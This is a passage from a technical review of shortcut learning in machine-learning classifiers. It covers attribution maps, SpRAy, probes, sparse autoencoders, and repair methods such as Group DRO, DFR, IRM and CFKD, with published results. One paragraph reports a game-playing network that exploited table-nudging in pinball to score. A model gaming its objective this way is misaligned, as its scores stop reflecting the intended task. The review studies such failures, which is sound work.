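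These tests have limits. A binding site lined with eleven phenylalanines is an extreme case, so a model's failure on it does not establish an error rate for natural proteins. In Jacobs (2025), *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Markus Lill, one of the researchers, points out that the models struggle most with unfamiliar proteins, which are the most promising targets for new drugs. The simulations also rest on approximations, so theory determines the answer only when the predicted effect is large. In many domains, theory cannot determine the answer at all, as when a model must decide whether a photograph shows a waterbird.

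### How many examples a subgroup needs

Examples that break a pattern are rare by definition, so tests often depend on small groups. Suppose a test set had only 56 waterbirds on land, as the Waterbirds training data do, and a model classified 42 of them correctly, an accuracy of 75%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such birds is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

where p̂ is the measured accuracy and n is the number of examples. Here this gives

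0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 56) = 0.75 ± 0.11

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%. The formula breaks down when a model gets everything right, because the interval then has no width. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would still get all 56 right about 6% of the time.

Testers would need about 290 examples to narrow the margin to 5 percentage points, and about 1,800 to narrow it to 2. If waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, a random sample would need about 25,000 images to include 290 of them. Collecting the rare cases deliberately is usually cheaper. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which gives a margin of 3.3 points at the same accuracy.

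Dividing the data into many groups also makes it more likely that some group will score badly by chance. If a model were 75% accurate on each of 20 groups of 56 examples, its worst group would typically score around 64%. D'Amour and colleagues faced this problem when they tested ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. The copies' accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall, so the researchers shuffled the skin types among the images to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance. Chance could easily explain the variation in a group of 437 images (p = 0.29), but less easily in one of 798 (p = 0.03). The researchers treated both results as exploratory.

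Even a large sample helps only if testers divide it by the right feature. Editing inputs also requires someone to suspect the shortcut, and altering a binding site tests only the physics the researchers chose to change. UNMASK uses a language model to guess shortcuts, but the model can suggest only patterns that fit in a short piece of code, so it can't find shortcuts such as topic or writing style. In the test on abusive comments, human annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups, and UNMASK's patterns covered all but "male" and "female".

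## Inspecting what a trained model relies on

Most behavioural tests depend on someone suspecting a shortcut or finding data in which it fails. Examining a model's internal calculations could remove that need, because any feature the model relies on must affect them. These calculations involve too many numbers to read directly, so researchers use several methods to summarise them.

### Attribution maps

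An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For images, researchers usually display it as a heatmap with one value per pixel.

In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its value, and the contributions add up to the score. In a neural network, the score has to be traced back through many layers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the network's score for one answer, such as "horse", and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The share that unit i receives, called its relevance, is

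R_i = Σ_j (z_ij ÷ Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j in the next layer. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 4 received contributions of 6 and 2 from two earlier units. They supplied three quarters and one quarter of its input, so they get relevances of 3 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The two approaches can give different results. In a linear model, for example, a feature with a weight of 3 and a value of 0 has a gradient of 3 but contributes nothing to the score.

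### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models trained to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public collection. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that computes statistics from small image patches and feeds them to a linear model. They did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks pictures with horses above the rest) of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively.

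The deep network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse".

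They first found the tag by looking at individual maps, which is too slow for a large collection. Their method for automating most of the work, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid, here 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide them into clusters with few links between them.
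4. Check how clearly the clusters separate, and have a person examine the distinct ones.

For the third and fourth steps, SpRAy records the links in a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. D is a diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has. The analysis uses the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

The number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of clusters with no links between them. Real clusters usually share a few links, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to 0 followed by a sudden jump. (In practice they used a rescaled version of L.)

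SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the maps, they found no such groups.

The horse result only confirmed what the researchers already knew, but SpRAy also revealed a shortcut they had missed when looking through maps for all 20 classes. They had padded photographs into squares for the deep network by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added plain blue strips, which the network used to recognise the class. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

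SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it should work best for shortcuts that appear in the same place each time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very rare exceptions when used to produce group labels.

### Testing explanations with planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations revealed them, because a striking example does not show how often explanation methods work. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each task, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

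Before testing any explanation, they confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcut. They took images that a network did not assign to the chosen class, added the planted feature and counted how often its answer changed to that class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every planted feature and class.

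They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for maps computed from plain gradients:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
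| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Spurious network against normal network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Network relying on blur, on blurred images, against a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

When an image contained the tag, the normal network's map highlighted it almost as much as the spurious network's map did, and slightly more for dogs. A developer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not tell whether the network relied on it. Three other attribution methods had the same problem. For the horse classifier, the researchers got better evidence by removing or adding the tag and seeing its answers change.

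The comparison on untagged images represents a developer who does not know about the tag and happens to look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, because weak similarity means that the two networks' maps did differ. But a developer usually has no normal network to compare with, and an unusual map of an untagged image would not show that a tag was the cause.

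Heatmaps were least useful for blur, even when the blurred area was in the image. Blur changes the texture of a large region without adding a distinct object, so a heatmap has little to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

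- attribution maps
- concept scores, which measure how a class's score responds to a concept that someone has defined with example images
- the training images that most influenced the prediction

| Explanation | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
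| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, so they raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject it. The median fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores work only if someone has thought to supply examples of the tag, so they are more useful for checking a suspicion than for raising one.

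The study does not rule out using explanations to find unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some kinds of explanation may work for this. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy, which covers a whole collection of images and would therefore include the tagged ones. They did test a method that cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

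### Turning maps into words

An attribution map shows which parts of an input a model relied on, but someone still has to recognise what those parts contain. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes automated part of that work for sound recordings in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (2026).

Researchers trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, they built a training set in which a second sound, such as laughter with applause, occurred in every clip of that class and in no clips of the other classes. For comparison, they built a matching set without the second sound.

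To explain a prediction, the researchers split the audio clip into tenth-of-a-second segments, silenced different combinations of them and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They used a simpler model to estimate each segment's importance from these results. They then silenced all but roughly the most important tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models described what remained. A text model searched these descriptions for concepts that recurred across 30 clips of a class and were absent from the other classes. The researchers kept a concept if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

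They also tested each classifier with and without the second sound to see whether it had learned the shortcut. Each score below is the average of the share of target-class clips the classifier recognised and the share of other clips it correctly excluded.

| Class and added sound | Score with added sound | Score without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
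| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | none |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly named three. For the fourth, wind, it gave "Continuous Sound", which is too vague to identify the shortcut, although a person could follow it up by listening to the clips. The dog classifier is a useful control because its clips contained clocks but it had not learned to rely on them, and the method did not list a clock among its concepts. One control is not enough to estimate how often the method would raise a false alarm.

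The lists also contained mistakes. The audio models apparently misclassified dense applause as "Explosion" and a small dog's high-pitched sounds as "Sneezing". Someone unfamiliar with the recordings could easily take either error for a shortcut.

### Probes

A probe tests whether a model's internal representation of an input contains information about an attribute, such as a patient's sex. This representation, called an embedding, is a list of numbers that the model's final layer uses to produce the answer. Researchers collect embeddings for inputs whose attribute they know, then train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the attribute from the embedding. If the classifier does better than guessing on held-out examples, the embedding contains information about the attribute.

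This resembles the detectability test in G-AUDIT, but that test asks what a network could read from the input, while a probe asks what a particular network has kept. Neither shows that a model uses the attribute. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, a for signs of pneumonia and b for the patient's sex, and the final layer computes

score = 2a + 0 × b

A probe can recover the patient's sex perfectly from b, even though b has no effect on the prediction. If the score were 2a + b, sex would affect every prediction, but the probe's result would be the same.

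A probe can also miss an attribute that is present. If patients belong to one group when a and b have the same sign and to another when the signs differ, no straight boundary separates the groups. A linear probe would fail, but a later layer could still use the information.

### Requiring several detectors to agree

Since every detector has blind spots, developers might run several and trust only what most of them find. In the preprint *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 detectors, including a probe. They generated embeddings from random numbers and shifted some of the numbers between two demographic groups. An effect size of 0 meant there was no shortcut to find.

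At an effect size of 0, when there was no shortcut to find, three of the 12 detectors flagged one every time, whether the embeddings had 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. A fourth always did so at 256 and 512 dimensions, and a fifth at 512. Requiring at least seven detectors to flag a shortcut eliminated the false alarms.

The rule missed the weakest planted shortcut, with an effect size of 0.2, which only five detectors reported. It found all those of 0.5 and above. Four of the 12 detectors never reported anything in these tests, because they depend on a training process or on predictions that artificial embeddings lack. Three others raised an alarm regardless of the data. Requiring seven of 12 detectors to agree was therefore stricter in practice, because it meant that four of the remaining five had to raise an alarm.

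Cajas and colleagues also examined embeddings of chest X-rays from two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, a probe could predict patients' sex almost perfectly from the RAD-DINO network's embeddings, with an F1 score of 0.990. Only six of 13 detectors flagged this signal, so a rule requiring seven would have missed it.

Probes did not detect race in either collection, but several other detectors did. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks represent race in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. The evidence for this is weak for RAD-DINO. Apart from the three detectors that always raise an alarm, only two detected race in its MIMIC-CXR embeddings. One of those two always raised false alarms on artificial embeddings with 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's have 768. The finding therefore depends mainly on the other detector, a clustering method.

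Finding information about an attribute in an embedding does not prove that the model relies on it. Requiring more detectors to agree does not prove it either, because most of them measure whether the information is present, not whether it affects the model's answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can look only for attributes that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's embeddings, finds candidate features without labels. *Position* (2025) recommends using it to discover unknown concepts. It converts each embedding x into a list of numbers z, often longer than x, and then reconstructs x from z. One common version minimises

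squared reconstruction error + λ × Σ|z_i|

The second term pushes most of the numbers in z to 0, and λ controls how strongly. Each position in z is a candidate feature, and people try to name it by looking at the inputs that make it nonzero. To search for shortcuts, they would look for features that affect an answer but respond to something irrelevant, such as a tag.

This works only if the autoencoder separates the features correctly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, some of which tended to occur together. On average, 11 were active at a time. An autoencoder that used 11 features per example recovered all 50 exactly. With 5 per example, it combined correlated features, and with 18 it also produced mixtures. In a real model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

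Such mixing could hide a shortcut, because a spurious feature is correlated with the answer. An autoencoder might represent a waterbird and the water behind it as one feature, and a person looking at the examples might label that feature "waterbird". The experiment shows how the tool can fail, but not how often it would find or miss shortcuts in a real model.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that, with thousands of candidate features, some will also match an answer by luck. By the earlier formula for chance correlations, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would have a correlation of about 0.14 with the answer across 1,000 inputs. Developers therefore need to check a promising feature on new data, then change it to see whether the model's answer changes.

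### Judging what inspection finds

Inspection can suggest shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for, such as the blue strips beside the aeroplanes. In the audio study, the concept "Crowd Noise" appeared for an applause classifier trained without any added laughter. The researchers checked the clips' labels and found crowd-related sounds in 21 of the 30. They had not planted this association, and a test designed around laughter would not have covered it.

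Whether crowd noise is a problem depends on where the classifier will be used. It may be a reliable clue to applause in concert recordings, but not in recordings of a busy station. It is harder to decide whether information about sex is a problem in chest X-rays. Cajas and colleagues point out that some of it may reflect real differences in anatomy, so a doctor would need to judge whether it is relevant to a particular diagnosis.

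Domain knowledge matters even more when people cannot interpret the input by looking at it. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts in data used to classify encrypted internet traffic. They ranked the fields in each data packet by how much they revealed about the label, then used knowledge of network protocols to sort the top candidates. A timestamp can identify a mobile app in one dataset, but someone who understands the protocol knows that devices may randomise timestamps or turn them off.

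Even a clear attribution map may not show whether a model's strategy would work outside the setting it was trained in. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network to play a pinball video game, and it scored better than human players. Its attribution maps showed that it ignored the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. This worked in the game, but someone familiar with real pinball machines would know that they tilt after a few strong pushes.

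## Repairs that use data and group labels instead of domain theory

Developers who have found a shortcut can try to remove it by changing how they train the model. The model is still data-only, and nobody has to write down the laws of the subject, which makes this approach the main alternative to theory-grounded modelling. Developers do have to supply information that ordinary training does not use, and each method needs it in a different form.

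### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1.2% of the images has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise, over all models, the maximum over groups of (average loss in the group)

Sagawa and colleagues developed a practical algorithm for this. It gives each group a weight q, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes a training example, computes the loss and updates the weight of the example's group:

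q ← q × e^(η × loss)

Here η is a step size. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and changes the model's parameters in proportion to q. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's and η is 0.01, its weight grows to 2.7 times the other's after 100 updates of each.

Group DRO also requires limiting how closely the network fits the training data. A large network can fit every training image, so the loss approaches zero in all groups and Group DRO has nothing left to reduce. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy on the celebrity portraits was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues limited the fit by stopping training early or by strengthening the usual penalty on large weights, which they made 10,000 times as strong for Waterbirds. With a stronger penalty, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the portraits rose to 86.7%, compared with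 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is an adjustable constant. When C is 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

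They then tuned three methods in the same way, including a simpler one that samples every group equally often:

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity portraits | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the trained model later classifies.

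### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs fewer labels. Developers train a network normally, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. The last layer is a linear classifier, so retraining it amounts to logistic regression on the network's embeddings.

Retraining the last layer can repair a network only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds that differ in how often the background matches the bird. It then evaluates each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against plain grey.

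| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognise the birds once the background was removed. It had learned features of the birds but gave the background too much weight. This is hard to reconcile with the *ExMap* result, in which removing the background lowered accuracy to 44.2%. The two experiments may have differed in what replaced the background or in how the researchers trained the networks.

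The Waterbirds networks had also been pretrained on a large image collection, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without pretraining. Its images, like those of Shah and colleagues, had a simple digit at the top and a harder core feature below. When the digit always matched the answer in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer, trained on balanced examples, could still identify the core feature with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. Cars and trucks were harder to tell apart, and the new layer did this well only if the digit didn't match the answer in some of the original training images, though 1% of them was enough.

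This is compatible with what Shah and colleagues found, because a network can learn a complex feature without using it. DFR's new last layer depends on that unused information.

DFR needs group labels only for the balanced set, but every group must appear in it. The set should also contain images the network wasn't trained on, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data works much worse.

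### Invariant Risk Minimization

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) uses environments instead of group labels. An environment is a set of data collected under the same conditions, for example at one hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. The aim is to

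minimise Σ_e R_e(w, Φ), provided that in every environment e no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

where R_e is the average loss in environment e.

Suppose developers have two equally large collections of bird pictures, each half waterbirds and half landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the first collection and 80% of the second. For a model that uses only the background, the best estimate of the probability that a picture with water shows a waterbird is therefore 95% in the first collection and 80% in the second. Ordinary training on both would produce an estimate of 87.5%, which is wrong for each. If the bird's shape is equally reliable in both collections, a model that uses only the shape can be optimal in both, so it satisfies the condition, unlike the background model.

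Comparing every possible classifier is impractical. The usual version of IRM multiplies the model's output by a number s and adds a penalty for each environment:

λ × (slope of R_e with respect to s, at s = 1)²

The slope is zero if neither strengthening nor weakening the output would reduce the loss. In the example, a stronger output would reduce the background model's loss in the first collection and a weaker one would reduce it in the second, so the penalty applies in both.

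Developers must label each example with its environment to use IRM, and the spurious pattern must vary between environments for IRM to reject it. If the background matched the bird in 95% of both collections, the background would pass IRM's test. Ye and colleagues describe later methods that infer the environments from the data, but these also depend on finding some variation in the pattern.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

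Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds examples that break the pattern. It starts with counterfactuals, which are edited copies of inputs that make the model change its answer. The procedure is:

1. For each image, use a generative model to make a realistic edited copy that the classifier assigns to the other class.
2. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the edit changed the core feature.
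3. If it did not, add the copy to the training data with the original image's label. Otherwise discard it.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate dark watermarks on photographs with smiling. An edit might darken the watermark on a picture of someone with a straight face. The classifier then predicts "smiling", but the teacher labels the picture "not smiling", and it enters the training data with the teacher's label.

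The method grew out of work on rat ovaries, which Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. Toxicologists count the follicles in ovary tissue and sort them by stage, which depends on the layers of cells around the egg. Attribution maps suggested that a network was not using those layers, but did not show what it used instead. Counterfactual edits to the images made follicles larger or smaller, which suggested that the network relied on size.

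CFKD needs no group labels and can work even if the training data contain no exceptions, but it needs a teacher who can judge the edits. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used simple artificial images to test how much the teacher matters. A human teacher improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images.

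### A comparison with few examples

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs in their 2026 reproducibility study: Group DRO, DFR, CFKD, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. They did not include IRM. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both use group labels to find a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from every example's representation. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to changes in that direction.

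There were five tasks:

- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The background's brightness is spurious.
- Smiling: is the person smiling? The watermark's opacity is spurious.
- Blond: is the person blond? The person's sex is spurious.
- Camelyon17: does the tissue contain cancer? The hospital's colour tint is spurious.
- Follicles: which stage is the follicle in? Its size is spurious.

For each of the first four tasks, the researchers built two datasets of 1,000 images. In one, the spurious feature matched the answer in 98% of images, which left two small groups with 8 training images and 2 validation images each. In the other, only one group was small. They used the 1,507 follicle images unchanged. For each dataset, all repairs started from the same ResNet-18, trained in the ordinary way.

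The main score was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. These are the results with true group labels, in per cent:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one small group | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two small groups | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
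| Smiling, one small group | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, two small groups | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, one small group | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, two small groups | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one small group | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles, as collected | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

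CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. It achieved nothing on one version of Camelyon17, where DFR did best.

Because true group labels are rarely available, Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. They got usable labels for five of the nine datasets. Each cell gives the score with true labels and then with SpRAy's:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
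|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, one small group | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, two small groups | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, one small group | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

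Scores fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and RR-ClArC left the follicle network worse than before the repair. Scores rose in five, which suggests that luck played a large part. With two validation images in a small group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is a poor guide for choosing between versions of a model. On the follicles, P-ClArC would have scored 81.1% instead of 76.6% if its direction had been computed differently, but the weaker version did better on the validation images.

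### How far to trust the winner

The 2026 study is not an independent test of CFKD. Bender is the first author of both the 2023 and 2025 papers on the method, and Delzer is the second author of the 2025 paper. The five CFKD scores in the 2025 paper reappear unchanged in the 2026 study, so they count as one set of results. However, DFR's score on the follicles rose from 73.3% in the 2025 paper to 82.7% in the 2026 study, and the uncorrected network's rose from 65.9% to 72.5%.

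CFKD also had information that the other methods lacked. Instead of a human expert, Delzer and Bender used as the teacher a network trained on a version of the data without the spurious pattern. Bender and colleagues had written in 2023 that such a teacher is unsuitable in practice, because anyone with those data should train the model on them directly. The comparison therefore shows how CFKD performs with a very good teacher, and a tired expert judging thousands of images might do less well.

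DFR and Group DRO worked under unfavourable conditions. On most datasets DFR had only 32 images to learn from, all from the training data. The network usually classified all of them correctly already, so retraining had almost no errors to correct. On the follicle dataset, where DFR had 93 images per group, it scored 1.2 points below CFKD on a test set of about 150 images. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to repair one that had already learned the shortcut.

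Delzer and Bender acknowledge most of these limits, and they chose scarce data because medical datasets are often small. Their results are good evidence that DFR and Group DRO perform poorly when a group has eight examples, but weaker evidence that CFKD is the best choice.

Pretraining may also reduce how much a repair improves a model. On Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues compared a network trained from scratch with a linear classifier built on UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. CFKD raised the first model's score from 55.3% to 78.7%, but the second's only from 70.6% to 75.2%.

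### Evidence that ordinary training does as well

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared special training methods, including IRM and Group DRO, with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Each dataset had several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained models on all but one environment, tested them on the one left out, and tuned every method with equal care. Ordinary training did about as well as the best of the special methods. The result is more credible because both researchers had helped develop IRM. Delzer and Bender report that later benchmarks have had mixed results, with some finding that ordinary training matched or beat the special methods.

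One reply is that these benchmarks test something else. On Waterbirds, the group labels identify the spurious feature, and the test set contains many more exceptions than the training data, while in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the methods knew only which environment each image came from, and the new environment could differ in any way. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that in many popular benchmarks, the spurious patterns do not change enough to hurt a model that relies on them, so these benchmarks cannot show the benefit of dropping a shortcut.

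The good performance of ordinary training also fits the finding behind DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues cite other researchers who found that ordinary training learns features that are useful in new environments, and that retraining the last layer on data from the new environment gives strong results. But this retraining requires data from the environment where the model will be used, which developers may not have.

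In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) question the more basic assumption that a model restricted to the causes of the outcome should transfer better because it avoids spurious features. They compared models on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, on subjects such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only the features that plausibly influence the outcome, both where they had been trained and in new places. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when applied in new places.

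This does not mean that spurious features are harmless. A feature can be a core feature without being a cause. Fever is an effect of flu, but it helps to predict flu in every country, and a model limited to causes would have to ignore it. The list of measured causes may also be incomplete, in which case other features can partly make up for the missing ones. Causal models should have their clearest advantage when an association reverses, but moving from one region to another may only weaken it. The objection by Salaudeen and colleagues may therefore apply here too. Even so, the result is a reason not to discard every feature that is not a cause, since doing so certainly reduces accuracy and the benefit depends on how conditions change.

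### Domain knowledge in the form of labels

The large gains from Group DRO and DFR depend on someone knowing which feature is spurious and labeling it in the data. Some methods try to avoid this by training a first network and treating the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the spurious pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that developers still tune these methods on validation data with many examples from the small groups, so they need to know the groups for tuning.

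SpRAy did not remove the need for this knowledge either. Delzer and Bender found that automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on plots of the attribution maps, already knowing which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results. SpRAy grouped Camelyon17 images by a black bar covering part of some images, and Blond images by background colour. Either could be a real, unplanned shortcut, but the datasets had no labels to check this.

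CFKD gets its domain knowledge from the teacher's decisions. When the method failed on Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender could not tell from the edited tissue images what had gone wrong, because judging them requires expertise in pathology.

The teacher can make fewer decisions if one label covers many edits. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), each edit follows a known direction in the representation of a fixed pretrained model, so a label for the direction applies to every edit along it and to every classifier built on that model. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 edits per direction, the teacher makes 10 decisions instead of 3,000. Someone still has to recognise what each direction changes and know whether it matters for the task.

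The layers of cells in a follicle, not its size, determine its stage. Group labels convey this one-sentence rule indirectly, through marks on hundreds of images, and they cover only the spurious feature that someone thought to mark. A network repaired this way may stop relying on size but still rely on the tint of the slide.

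## The argument for building on established theory

Toxicologists could, in principle, build their rule about follicle stages directly into a model instead of conveying it through labels. Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues made the general case for doing this in the sciences in *Theory-guided Data Science* (2016; published in a journal in 2017). They classify ways of combining theory with learning and illustrate them with examples from existing studies, but report no new experiments.

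### Premises and conclusion

The argument has three premises:

1. Scientific data are scarce and unrepresentative. A typical problem has many variables, few examples with known answers, and relationships that change over time.
2. Many different models therefore fit the data about equally well. Some of them rely on spurious patterns and still do well on held-out data.
3. Discarding the models that contradict known laws makes the result depend less on which examples happened to be in the training data, and probably adds little error of its own.

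The conclusion is that the surviving models should do better on new cases. Karpatne and colleagues don't apply the first premise to tasks such as translation and object recognition, where developers may have billions of examples.

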